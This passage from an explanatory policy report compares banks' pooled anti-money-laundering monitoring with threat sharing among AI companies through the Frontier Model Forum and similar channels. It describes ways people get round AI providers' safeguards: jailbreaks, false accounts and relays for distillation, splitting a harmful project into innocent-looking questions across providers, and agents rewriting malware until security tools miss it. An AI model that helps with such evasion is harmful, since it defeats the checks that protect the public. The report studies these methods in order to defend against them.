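This would let an AI provider enforce a limit of one account per person without collecting passports. Bans would also last longer, since a banned person could not return under a new email address. The provider could attach a history of requests to a stable identity, even if it never learned the person's name.

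The issuer would still need some way to recognise people who apply twice. Worldcoin, which issues such credentials, does this by scanning people's irises. This can include people without documents, but it raises privacy concerns of its own. If the issuer requires a passport instead, people without one remain excluded. An emigrant could avoid revealing their nationality, but Anthropic would then need separate proof that they live in a supported country.

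People can still sell or lend personhood credentials. The iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya came from a black market in Worldcoin identities. A relay operator with a genuine credential could still forward hundreds of strangers' requests, and a stolen API key would work as before. Someone who split a project among three providers, asking each one four questions, would have a different code at each, and the providers could not match the codes even if they compared their records.

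## Banks that pool data to find layered money

To follow layered money, banks need a code for each account that is the same at every bank, which is the opposite of a personhood credential. Several groups of banks have built or tested systems that work this way, and their results give some idea of how much more banks can find by pooling data than by working alone.

### Adding up deposits in the United States

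American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. A bank must also treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. It adds up deposits and withdrawals separately, across all its branches.

This rule depends on what the bank knows. If the drug dealer's eight acquaintances had each deposited $9,000 at the same bank on the same day, and the staff had known whose money it was, the bank would have had to report $72,000. They used several banks, so none received the full amount.

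The crime of structuring is broader than banks' duty to add up a customer's transactions. It applies whether a person uses one bank or several, and even if the money was earned legally. The maximum sentence is usually five years in prison. In 1994 the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement the same year. The IRS used the law to seize money from small businesses that had deposited legal earnings in amounts just under $10,000, until it changed its policy in 2014. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

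American banks may also ask each other about suspicious customers. FinCEN's *Section 314(b) Fact Sheet* explains that section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets them exchange information about people, organisations and countries to identify and report possible money laundering or terrorist financing. Each bank must first register with FinCEN and check that the other has done so. It must keep what it learns confidential and may not reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report. In return, the law protects it from being sued for sharing.

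Taking part is voluntary, and banks still find sharing difficult more than twenty years after the programme began in 2002, according to Datos Insights' *Breaking Down Barriers*. A bank also has to suspect something and know which bank to ask before it can make a request. Joint investigations in the United States that start from a law enforcement case identify about five times as many subjects on average, according to the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's *Lessons in Private-Private Financial Information Sharing to Detect and Disrupt Crime*, but the banks in those investigations already had a lead.

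### A loop through three banks

Suppose one person secretly controls three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each with an account at a different bank. The companies pay each other for work that nobody does, so that each appears to have customers and income. Criminal money that arrives later will look like more of the same business. The table shows what each bank can see in one week.

| Bank | Money in | Money out |
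|---|---|---|
| Alder's bank | €48,000 from Cedar on Wednesday | €50,000 to Birch on Monday |
| Birch's bank | €50,000 from Alder on Monday | €49,000 to Cedar on Tuesday |
| Cedar's bank | €49,000 from Birch on Tuesday | €48,000 to Alder on Wednesday |

Each bank sees its customer receive money from one company and pay another, as most businesses do. Alder's bank doesn't know that Birch paid Cedar, so it can't tell that the money Alder received on Wednesday is most of what Alder paid out on Monday.

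If the banks pool their records, a program can find the loop as follows:

1. Each bank lists its customers' payments, with the sender's account, the receiver's account, the amount and the time. It replaces the account numbers with codes, and all three banks use the same code for the same account.
2. The program receives six records, because both banks involved in a payment record it. It merges them into three payments.
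3. It treats the accounts as points and the payments as arrows between them.
4. From each point, it follows the arrows forward in time and looks for routes that return to the start within a few days with most of the money intact.
5. It finds the route from Alder through Birch and Cedar back to Alder, with 4% of the money missing, and alerts the three banks, which know who their customers are.

Honest businesses can form loops too. A farmer may buy feed from a merchant, who pays a haulier, who buys vegetables from the farmer. The amounts would usually differ more, but the program can't reliably distinguish honest loops from laundering, so someone at a bank still has to check whether the companies do any real work.

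National financial intelligence units already combine reports from many banks. FIU-Nederland's *Annual review 2024* describes networks of dozens of companies, sometimes more, that seemed to exist only to conceal money laundering. But these units depend largely on what banks choose to report, and the three banks in the example each had little reason to report.

### The Dutch attempt to search nearly everyone

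Five Dutch banks (ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank) created Transaction Monitoring Netherlands, or TMNL, to look for patterns like this. Together they handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*. ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring* reports that the banks pooled a year's transactions in a pilot. At the time, Dutch law did not let banks outsource their transaction monitoring, so TMNL could only supplement each bank's own checks.

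The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes the system in *Project Aurora* (2023). TMNL monitored only payments by businesses. Before sending the data, the banks replaced account numbers, company names and company registration numbers with codes that TMNL could not turn back into names.

The Dutch government drafted a bill that would let banks outsource monitoring and pool far more data. Privacy bodies, including the Dutch data protection authority, called TMNL a form of mass surveillance, according to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher. The Council of State, which advises on bills, was unusually critical of the lack of data safeguards. The government then added 18 subparagraphs on personal data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

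Meanwhile, the European Union was preparing its own rules on joint monitoring, as part of the anti-money-laundering regulation that applies from July 2027. A Dutch government document, *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring uit het AML-pakket*, compares them with the bill:

| | Dutch bill | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Banks in the Netherlands | All firms in the EU with anti-money-laundering duties, and public bodies |
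| Whose data they may pool | All customers, except for private individuals' payments under €100 | Customers linked to a higher risk, or who need further checks to establish this |
| What they may pool | Payments, but not those classed as unusual | Customer details, beneficial owners and payments, including suspicious ones if the financial intelligence unit agrees |
| Checks beforehand | No formal role for supervisors | Supervisors verify the safeguards |

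The EU rules let more firms share more kinds of information, but about far fewer customers, which can hide the loop. If only Birch's bank considers its customer high-risk, the pool includes Birch's two payments but not Cedar's payment to Alder. The program can find the loop only if at least two of the three companies are in the pool, and launderers try to use companies that look ordinary.

The case for the restriction is that searching everyone's payments to find a few criminals intrudes on customers who are nearly all innocent. Birgit Snijder-Kuipers, a professor of anti-money-laundering compliance, points out in PrivacyWeb's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken* that the restriction also leaves room for other kinds of cooperation. But banks often can't tell which customers are high-risk until they see what happens at other banks, and TMNL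 was meant to solve that problem.

News came in February 2024 that TMNL could not continue in its existing form, according to Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*. In July, TMNL announced that it would halt its existing work and redesign its operations for the EU rules, as The Paypers' *TMNL adapts its operations to the AMLR* (2024) reports.

The clearest published benefit is an 85% saving in bank analysts' time on financial intelligence tasks, which the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime credits to TMNL. That figure does not measure how many launderers TMNL found that the banks would have missed.

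### Singapore's three levels of suspicion

Singapore chose a system in which suspicion prompts banks to share data. Its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, launched a platform called COSMIC in April 2024 for six banks, including Citibank, according to The National Law Review. The banks can use it to share information about business customers related to three risks: misuse of companies, misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

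How much a bank may share depends on how suspicious the customer looks:

| Step | Level of suspicion | What the bank may do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer shows some warning signs | Ask another participating bank for relevant information |
| Provide | The warning signs are stronger | Send information to another affected bank without being asked |
| Alert | The signs are strong, and the bank has reported the customer and decided to end or refuse the relationship | Add the customer to a watchlist for the other participants |

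A special law lets the banks share this information despite their duty of confidentiality and protects them from civil liability if they act with reasonable care and in good faith. Sharing was voluntary when the platform opened.

If Birch's bank noticed that Birch had no employees, it could ask Cedar's bank about the €49,000 payment. The answer might show that Cedar passed the money to Alder, which had paid Birch the day before. But no bank would ask unless someone at one of the three became suspicious.

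COSMIC therefore exposes far fewer innocent customers than TMNL would have under the Dutch bill, but it is less likely to find schemes in which every account looks normal. It is closer to section 314(b), but it uses a shared platform and fixed levels of suspicion.

Singapore's police also run an anti-scam centre that works with more than 180 organisations, including banks, telephone companies and online marketplaces. The centre recovered over S$140 million in 2025, when victims reported losses of more than S$900 million, according to FATF's *Information Sharing to Combat Illicit Finance* (2026). A scam victim usually notices the loss and can tell the police where the money went. Layered drug money has no such victim, so these results are weak evidence of how well COSMIC works.

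### Project Aurora's simulated economy

With real data, it is hard to measure how much pooling helps because nobody knows how many launderers the banks missed. BIS avoided this problem in Project Aurora by creating artificial payments, so it knew which accounts were criminal.

The project team mapped relationships among 155,250 people and businesses, such as who employed whom and who shopped where. They modelled these relationships on real payment behaviour and then simulated two months of payments through 29 financial institutions in six countries. Each record contained only basic details, such as the sender, receiver, amount, time and payment method.

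They then added two kinds of laundering. In the layering schemes, money spread from one account to more and more accounts, then moved through fewer and fewer until it reached a final account. At each step, a little was taken out to pay the people who lent their accounts. The other schemes began with cash deposits below the reporting threshold. Every scheme finished within 14 days.

The team tested detection programs on the data that one institution could see, then on one country's data, then on data from all six countries. One program used fixed rules, as many banks do. The others used machine learning, and most learned from examples marked as criminal or legitimate. The best was a graph neural network, which learns from the connections between accounts as well as from what each account does.

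At a single institution, the fixed rules found at most 25% of the launderers. Machine learning found more than twice as many from the same data and raised about 40% fewer false alarms. With one country's data, most of the models trained on labeled examples raised about 75% fewer false alarms than a single institution's rules. The graph neural network found about 80% of the launderers when given data from all six countries.

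BIS also reports that pooled analysis can find up to three times as many launderers as a single institution's rules. Much of that improvement comes from better software, which a bank could use without sharing data. The rest comes from pooling, which raises the share of launderers found from somewhat more than half to about three quarters or four fifths.

Results would probably be worse in practice, because the simulation was simpler than real banking. All the institutions used the same data format, no details were missing, the models could learn from correctly labeled examples, and the launderers never changed their methods. The differences between the three views are therefore more informative than the percentages.

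### A smaller gain in Project Hertha

BIS and the Bank of England made a stricter comparison in *Project Hertha*. They simulated a year of British retail payments, with 1.8 million accounts, 308 million transactions and 2,000 laundering schemes. They then used equivalent machine-learning models to compare banks working alone with the operator of the payment system that connects them.

The operator could see payments between all the banks, but only their time, amount, purpose and coded accounts. Each bank knew much more about its own customers, including their cash and card use. When the banks and the operator each flagged the 1% of accounts they rated riskiest, the banks found 44% of the illicit accounts and the operator found 39%. When the banks added the operator's risk scores to their own models, they found 49%.

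The improvement was larger for kinds of laundering that the models had not seen before. Working alone, the banks found 33% of the accounts involved, and with the operator's help they found 41%. The operator helped most with schemes that spread money over many accounts at different banks, and for some of these the accuracy doubled. It helped much less when a scheme involved few accounts or mixed cash with electronic payments.

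Hertha did not pool the banks' full records, include business accounts or follow money abroad, so its results may understate what a broader system could find. But they do show that a wide view of payments can't fully replace what a bank knows about its customer.

### Matching accounts without showing names

The simplest protection is the one TMNL used, which is to replace each identifier with a code. A bank can calculate the code with a secret key that it shares with the other banks:

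code = f(key, account number)

The same account then has the same code in every bank's records, so the analyst can find the loop without knowing the companies' names. But the codes do not make the data anonymous. Suppose Birch paid a supplier €4,317.22 on 3 March. If the supplier obtained the pooled data, it could find that payment, learn Birch's code and read the rest of Birch's payments. Anyone with the key could also calculate the code for any account number.

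Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. In Aurora, a central computer compared encrypted identifiers and treated two as the same customer if the difference between them was small enough. This process didn't reveal customers' names to the central computer, but it did reveal which records belonged together. Whoever holds the decryption key can identify the customers. The team wanted to encrypt all the payment data this way, but the encrypted data was too large to process, even with 70 gigabytes of memory.

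They therefore encrypted only the identifiers and protected the other data with local differential privacy, in which each institution adds random errors to its figures before sharing them. It might report 16 trading partners for a company that had 14. The errors make the company harder to recognise but largely preserve the overall patterns. Larger errors protect customers better but make detection less accurate. Someone with enough outside information might still identify a customer.

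In federated learning, each institution keeps its own payment records. A central computer sends each institution a copy of a detection model. The institution trains the copy on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model's settings, which the computer combines to improve the shared model. An attacker may be able to reconstruct some of the original data from those changes.

BIS tested four combinations of these techniques. The table shows the best results for each and compares its false alarms with those from a single institution's fixed rules.

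| Arrangement | Launderers found | Fewer false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Each country pools its data | about 60% | close to 80% |
| Each country pools its data, and all train a shared model | about 70% | over 75% |
| All countries pool their data | about 75% | 80% |
| Nobody pools data, but all train a shared model | unclear | 40% |

The report gives inconsistent figures for the last arrangement. One passage puts the share of launderers it found slightly below 70%, while the summary says it found twice as many as the fixed rules, which would be about 50%. Either way, it reduced false alarms no more than machine learning at a single institution did. Alder's bank can learn from a shared model what suspicious accounts tend to look like, but not that Birch paid Cedar.

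When the countries pooled all their data, the privacy techniques reduced the share of launderers found from about 80% to 75%. That seems a small loss, though the simulation did not test how well the protections would withstand a determined attack.

### False alarms and closed accounts

BIS cites estimates that 90 to 95% of the alerts from banks' rule-based systems are false. A bank at the top of that range receives 95 false alerts for every five correct ones. If Aurora's best result with protected data carried over exactly, the bank would instead receive 19 false alerts and 15 correct ones. That would be a large improvement, but more than half of its alerts would still be about innocent customers.

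A bank can reduce the share of false alerts by investigating only the riskiest accounts. In Project Hertha, 5% of the payment system's 500 riskiest accounts were false alarms. But when the operator flagged enough accounts to find 51% of the illicit ones, 73% of the flagged accounts were innocent.

False alarms do more harm when banks share them. A customer wrongly suspected by one bank can usually go to another. But if the first bank's warning reaches every other bank, the customer may lose several accounts at once or be unable to open a new one. The banks may also treat each other's caution as confirmation, although all are relying on the same mistake.

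Banks have a financial reason to drop suspicious customers instead of investigating them. The director of one large institution told a financial supervisor that a single manual review wipes out the economic benefit of an ordinary customer. Laws against warning suspects limit what a bank can tell the customer, which makes mistakes harder to correct.

Suspicion can also spread to similar companies. In a Saudi case that FATF describes, a bank noticed that a company selling phones was paying a biochemical company. The authorities froze the company's assets and are prosecuting one person. After a workshop about the case, other banks began to check companies in similar businesses more closely. This may help them find more criminals, but honest phone sellers will also be questioned more.

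The EU rules require a bank to make its own assessment rather than act on pooled information alone. Singapore's central bank also expects banks to assess customers themselves and give them a chance to explain before closing their accounts. These rules help only if banks spend time on the assessment, and outsiders cannot easily check whether they do.

Pooled data is also an attractive target for thieves, because someone who broke in could learn about payments at many banks and perhaps find out which accounts the analysts suspected.

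### Learning from confirmed cases

Detection models need feedback on which of their past alerts were correct. In Hertha, models trained on labelled examples found 39% of the illicit accounts. Models that only looked for unusual behaviour found 6%, and more than nine in ten of the accounts they flagged were legitimate.

Real banks have far fewer reliable examples than the researchers did. They report suspicions to the authorities but often do not learn what happened next, because an investigation may take years and the police may have to keep it secret. A bank can instead train a model on its own decisions, such as which accounts it closed, but the model will repeat the bank's mistakes. If several banks share the model, the mistakes spread to all of them.

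FATF therefore considers two-way feedback a mark of a good partnership between banks and the authorities. It counts at least 84 such partnerships worldwide, though many mainly discuss trends and methods rather than individual customers. Britain's goes further, with a joint team of public and private analysts who study large shared datasets and send their findings to both the authorities and the banks.

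### Identifiers, double records and legal cover

Pooling works for bank payments partly because an account number identifies the same account at every bank. Alder's bank and Birch's bank both use Birch's account number for the payment between them, so they can calculate the same code. AI providers have no shared identifier for a user with accounts at several companies.

The program that finds the loop cannot tell from account numbers that one person controls all three accounts. BIS suggests that payment messages should include the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code for companies that links to information about who owns them. This helps only if that information is true, and it can be misleading if a nominee is listed in place of the real owner.

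Both banks involved in a transfer also record it, so a pool is less vulnerable to gaps. If Cedar's bank refused to take part, Birch's bank would still have a record of the payment to Cedar, and Alder's bank would have a record of the payment from Cedar. The program could find the whole loop from those two banks' records. It could not follow the money if Cedar withdrew it in cash or moved it into a cryptocurrency through a company outside the pool.

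Banks also need legal permission to share data. American banks have section 314(b), and Singapore passed a law for COSMIC. In Britain, the terms and conditions of seven banks in a joint project let them share data without notifying customers, if the purpose is to meet their legal duty to prevent financial crime. Britain's financial regulator is observing the project, which has eased concerns about accidental breaches of data protection law, according to The National Law Review. The Dutch banks had the identifiers and the double records, and built a working system before a law clearly allowed it.

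## Threat sharing among AI companies

AI companies warn each other about some of the misuse they find, but they have not announced any pool of customer records like the banks'. Their main shared channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The companies also contact each other directly, as Anthropic did when it found that the dating-app studio was using other providers' models.

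### The agreement of March 2025

In March 2025 the Forum's six members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced AI models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published in May, lists three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, which means tampering with the material a model learns from.
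- **Threats** are attempts to get into models without permission or to manipulate them. Members may share who might be responsible, how they work and what technical traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

Most of the operations Anthropic has described would fit the definition of a threat, because the people behind them used false accounts, stolen keys or relays. The definition fits less well when a paying customer uses a real name and asks harmless-looking questions, since that customer has permission to use the model and may not be manipulating it.

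The agreement also limits members to nine uses of the information they receive, all for safety and security. These include detecting threats, profiling the people behind them, repairing weaknesses, testing models and preparing for incidents. Members may also use the information to create training data that closes a known safety gap. A company that receives a collection of jailbreaks can therefore train its model to resist them, but may not use the collection to make its product more competitive in other ways.

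The Frontier Model Forum has published few details of the results. Its *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used shared information to write guidance and build test sets for questions about biology and computer security that have both harmless and harmful uses. In May the Forum called the first year "promising" and credited the agreement with concrete improvements at member companies, but it did not give the number of warnings exchanged, accounts closed or attacks stopped. Because the companies support the Forum, its assessment is weak evidence without such figures.

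### The extension to distillation

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) came out on 23 February, the day Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude. Like Anthropic, it said that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards.

On 6 April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, treated the news as an announcement by the companies. According to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), they also planned to report publicly on what they found.

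The Frontier Model Forum does not seem to have changed its rules to cover distillation. Its *FMF Information Sharing* still listed the original three categories in June and did not mention distillation. A change may have been unnecessary, because a lab that uses thousands of false accounts is already getting access without permission.

The Frontier Model Forum's membership has not visibly grown. In February the Forum planned to try sharing threat information with companies outside it, starting with other developers of advanced models, and in May it was still working on this. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a US House subcommittee in June that it had six members (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). As of September, the Forum's *Publications* page listed no announcement of new members, outside partners or a wider scope.

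### Four kinds of information

AI companies can share attack methods, technical indicators, the identities of banned customers, or the content of requests. Suppose again that someone splits a harmful project into twelve innocent-looking questions and sends four to each of three providers. The table shows how much sharing each kind of information would help the providers detect the project.

| Information | Do companies share it now? | Would it reveal the split project? |
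|---|---|---|
| Attack methods, such as jailbreaks | Yes, through the Forum | Only if the questions rely on a known trick |
| Technical indicators, such as network addresses | Yes, privately and in public reports | Only if one provider is already suspicious and the person left the same traces at another |
| Identities of banned customers | In individual cases | Only after one provider has banned the person |
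| Content of requests | No routine exchange is publicly known | Yes, if the providers can also tell which requests came from the same person |

Companies can easily share a description of a jailbreak because it need not mention any customer, and the description helps other companies block the same jailbreak. But none of the twelve questions uses a jailbreak, because each is a request that the provider would normally answer.

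Technical indicators can connect accounts or websites that look unrelated. Anthropic found that a French advertising agency had used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. The sites were presented as independent newsrooms, but a technical identifier showed that one account operated all of them. Anthropic published the identifier and a sample of the sites so that other companies could find the rest of the network on their own services.

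Indicators can become outdated quickly. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic tracked had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrite it until they no longer did. A company that received a description of the old version could have missed the new one. Operators of account pools also replace their email addresses and payment cards. One of Alibaba's two main pools used disposable email addresses, virtual cards and residential proxies, which send traffic through home internet connections.

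A banned customer's identity stays useful for longer, especially if the provider has checked a passport. But a provider can warn others about a customer only after banning or at least suspecting them, and four harmless questions probably wouldn't lead to a ban or suspicion.

To recognise the split project, someone would have to read the three sets of questions together and know that they came from one person. If the providers shared the questions without a common identifier, they could not tell one attacker from several strangers, and with only the identifier they would learn just that one person had accounts with all three, which is normal.

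A verified passport number could serve the same purpose for AI providers as an account number does for banks. The providers could compare coded versions of the numbers, using privacy techniques like those banks have tested, and look at content only when an account matched. However, Anthropic and OpenAI verify only some of their users, and a relay's customers would all appear under the operator's passport. Someone would also have to decide when a match justified reading a customer's requests. Waiting until one provider became suspicious would miss the twelve questions, while comparing every customer's requests would mean searching millions of innocent people's conversations.

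### What happened after companies warned each other

A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a Kenyan account that was producing political tweets. Anthropic closed the account and built a detector for the same behaviour. The operation was small, and Anthropic found no sign that the tweets had reached real people outside a network of fake accounts and local influencers. The operator also used the same method to advertise shops, so the account may have been part of an ordinary marketing business.

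Tips can also come from outside the industry. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic. The operator used Claude to prepare daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the project says Wagner set up. The investigators also confirmed the identities of people in the network. Anthropic removed the account, but the station had already been broadcasting the material. Most of what Anthropic saw looked like a local journalist's work, whereas investigators on the ground could connect the broadcasts to Wagner.

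Different companies can also see different stages of one operation. In July 2026 Microsoft described a method of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi. In September Anthropic reported that the Russian espionage group had used this method, and described how the group used Claude to build tools and process stolen data. Anthropic did not explain whether the companies had helped each other during the attacks.

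The biology platform is the clearest case in which sharing did not stop an operator, as it was back within days. Anthropic also passed details of the dating apps to other AI companies, Apple and Google, but has not reported what they did with the information.

Anthropic also shared information about some weapons developers when it found that they were using other companies' services. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and split the work across sessions to hide its purpose. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned partners in government and industry. But the group had already built simulation software that it could run offline, so it could have continued part of the work even if every AI company had banned it at once.

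All of these warnings began when someone noticed something suspicious. No published case describes companies discovering a project by combining requests that each company had considered harmless. Such a discovery might stay secret, but the Forum's published categories do not include the customer records needed to make one.

### The companies outside the Forum

Just Security points out that the Forum has no startups or smaller companies as members, and that SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is not a member either. Someone banned by several members can therefore turn to a provider that never received a warning about them. A small provider may also lack the staff to investigate the warnings it does receive.

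Routing services are also outside these sharing arrangements, although they may be the best placed to notice a project split across providers, since all twelve questions could pass through one account there. A provider that wanted help would need to ask the routing service about that customer, and the service would need a reason to answer. A service that keeps no text could supply little more than account details and request times.

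Three of the Forum's members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, run the largest cloud platforms for AI models. Their membership could help detect misuse when the model's developer does not receive the text of prompts and responses, as with Claude on Amazon Bedrock, but they do not necessarily share records from their cloud businesses. Smaller cloud companies and resellers do not belong to the Forum.

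Many companies run open-weight models for paying customers. They can monitor requests as other providers can, but the threat-sharing group has only six members. When people run models at home, no company has records of their use to share.

Sharing with Chinese labs is harder because the Forum's American members accuse several of them of theft and are unlikely to send them details of how they detect it. Yet people also misuse the Chinese labs' models. Anthropic saw some of this misuse only because Moonshot was secretly forwarding its customers' requests to Claude. One customer, who Anthropic believes was probably linked to the Chinese military, wanted to know whether a person filmed by hundreds of surveillance cameras was behaving abnormally. Chinese and American companies might still be willing to share a few kinds of warnings that reveal nothing about their customers, such as warnings about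 jailbreaks that produce instructions for a biological weapon.

### Lantern's shared signals

Online platforms have gone further in fighting child sexual abuse. An offender may meet a child in a game and then move the conversation to a messaging app, so each company sees only part of what happens. In November 2023 the Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies, launched a programme called Lantern to help companies combine what each of them sees.

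A company in Lantern uploads "signals" about accounts or material that broke its rules. A signal may be an email address, a username, a web link or a digital fingerprint of a known abusive image. Other participants compare the signals with activity on their own services. The Tech Coalition tells them to treat a match as a clue rather than proof, and each company investigates and decides how to respond under its own rules.

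During Lantern's trial, the file-storage company Mega shared links that helped Meta remove more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and accounts. According to the Tech Coalition, participants uploaded about 296,000 new signals in 2024, which brought the total to just over a million, and took action against about 102,000 accounts. These figures do not show how many accounts the companies would have found anyway or closed by mistake, but they give a much better idea of the programme's scale than the Forum has given of its own.

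AI companies could copy much of Lantern's arrangement for banned accounts. An email address or payment detail shared by one provider might reveal an account at another, which could investigate before acting. Lantern shows that competitors can exchange account details through a lasting programme, not just occasional tips.

This kind of sharing would be less useful for harmless-looking requests. An abusive image is illegal wherever it appears, and a company can recognise a known one from its fingerprint. A question about a laboratory technique is not illegal in itself, and thousands of students may ask it. Lantern's participants also start from an account or item that someone has already found to be abusive, whereas the providers in the example have no such account or item to upload.

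### Antitrust law

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices or to refuse to serve a customer. AI companies that share information about customers could be accused of both. A report on a distillation campaign might show how much a customer bought and what it paid. If several providers then banned the customer at the same time, the customer could argue that they had agreed to do so.

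In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could generally share cybersecurity information without breaking antitrust law. FDD notes that this assurance did not cover information that might reveal business details or affect prices. It argues that distillation falls outside the assurance, because companies may need to share large amounts of user data to detect it.

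A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but Just Security reports that this often takes months. That is too slow to stop an operator who can replace banned accounts within days. Just Security considers the lack of a coordinated response to distillation a good example of how fear of antitrust law prevents useful cooperation. The Forum's members did begin to cooperate on distillation, though the law may have made them share less.

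People who want to reduce this uncertainty disagree about how much the law needs to change. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. FDD wants the two agencies to update their 2014 position. It also wants Congress to expand the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies legal protection when they exchange certain information about cyberattacks, so that it explicitly covers cooperation among AI companies.

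Antitrust guidance would probably be quicker, but it would not prevent customers or competitors from suing. Congress could protect companies from such lawsuits by passing an exemption, but one that was too broad could also protect agreements that have little to do with safety, such as a joint decision to exclude a cheaper rival. This risk is plausible in the case of distillation, because the companies that want to cooperate against it would also benefit from weaker competition.

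The risk depends on the type of information shared. Members can describe a jailbreak or share a criminal's network address without mentioning prices, and the 2014 statement seems to fit such cases well. A shared list of customers whom every member must refuse would be much riskier. Companies can reduce the risk if each one decides separately what to do with a warning, as in Lantern.

### Privacy and trade secrets

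Privacy law also treats the four kinds of information differently. In the European Union, names, email addresses and often network addresses count as personal data, so a company needs a legal ground to share them. The EU's data protection regulation recognises preventing fraud and protecting networks as possible grounds. A provider could cite these grounds to share details of an account that someone opened with a stolen card. It would find it much harder to justify sharing an ordinary customer's questions on the basis that they might one day form part of something harmful.

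American law generally restricts the sharing of account records less than the sharing of message content. The Stored Communications Act limits when a company that carries or stores communications may voluntarily disclose their content. How far the act applies to conversations with an AI model is not settled. Business customers usually have contracts that also protect their data, and providers have little content to share from customers with zero data retention.

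Companies also have their own secrets to protect. A provider that explains how it recognised an account pool gives its competitors part of its detection method, and a leak could help the pool's operator. Sharing a successful jailbreak reveals a weakness in the provider's product. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property, and the nine permitted uses exclude commercial use of what members learn. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a member had broken that rule, since the same engineers may work on safety and on the product. Members can protect themselves by sharing only the result of an investigation, such as a list of network addresses, but recipients then find it harder to judge whether the result is right.

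### When one company's mistake spreads

As with banks, a false warning does more damage if several companies act on it. The Russian emigrants who reported losing their Claude accounts could still try ChatGPT. If the providers copied each other's bans, these people might lose access to all the leading models at once and never learn which company had banned them first.

Some technical indicators point to innocent people. If a criminal used a stolen API key and the provider shared the account's name without realising this, other companies might ban the victim. The network address of a residential proxy belongs to a household that may know nothing about the traffic. Anthropic found that two operations linked to Chinese security agencies used the same exit point of a commercial VPN. The shared exit point helped to connect them, but the VPN's other subscribers may have used it too.

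Providers can reduce the danger by treating every warning as a reason to investigate. They would also need to know what evidence supported each warning and when it was likely to go out of date. If the company that sent a warning reversed its decision on appeal, it would have to tell every company it had warned. The Forum's May brief does not describe a procedure for this. The need for one may be small while members mostly share jailbreaks and weaknesses, but it would grow quickly if they began to exchange customers' identities.

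Too many warnings would also cause mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that information without context or clear relevance can overwhelm the people who receive it. An analyst with hundreds of warnings to check may ban every matching account without investigating.

### Proposals for a government-backed centre

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) under the Department of Homeland Security. Several industries, including banking, already have such centres, which companies use to warn one another about cyberattacks. The new centre would let AI companies share information about threats with one another and with the government. According to FDD, a senior official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said in February 2026 that there was no timeline for setting it up.

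FDD wants the administration to move faster. Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels, because building on trusted relationships is quicker than creating an institution. These include the Forum's agreement and the voluntary arrangements many developers have with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Meserole has an interest in this answer because he runs one of the channels, but the delay to the AI-ISAC supports his point about speed. The stronger argument for a new centre is that it could admit the routing services, cloud companies and small providers that the Forum leaves out. The joint advisory in September also called for shared intelligence on distillation.

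Companies may hesitate to tell a government agency about their weaknesses if the public could later request the documents or another agency could use them to penalise the company. Meserole therefore asked for clear rules on when voluntarily shared information could become public. Customers have a different concern. If a centre held account details or requests, the government could see what people ask AI models. A centre that received only attack methods and technical indicators would worry customers less, but it could not recognise a harmful project split into questions that each seem harmless.

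Lawmakers can also require companies to report serious incidents. A law California passed in 2025 requires large AI developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes such reporting, which a company makes to an authority after a specific event, from information sharing, which goes in several directions and can begin before anything has happened. The Forum warns that companies would share less if voluntary sharing could trigger a duty to report. Its members would have to comply with any such duty, so they have a reason to want it narrow. But even a broad duty would apply only after an event, and when misuse is spread across providers, each may have answered only a few ordinary questions and have no event to report.
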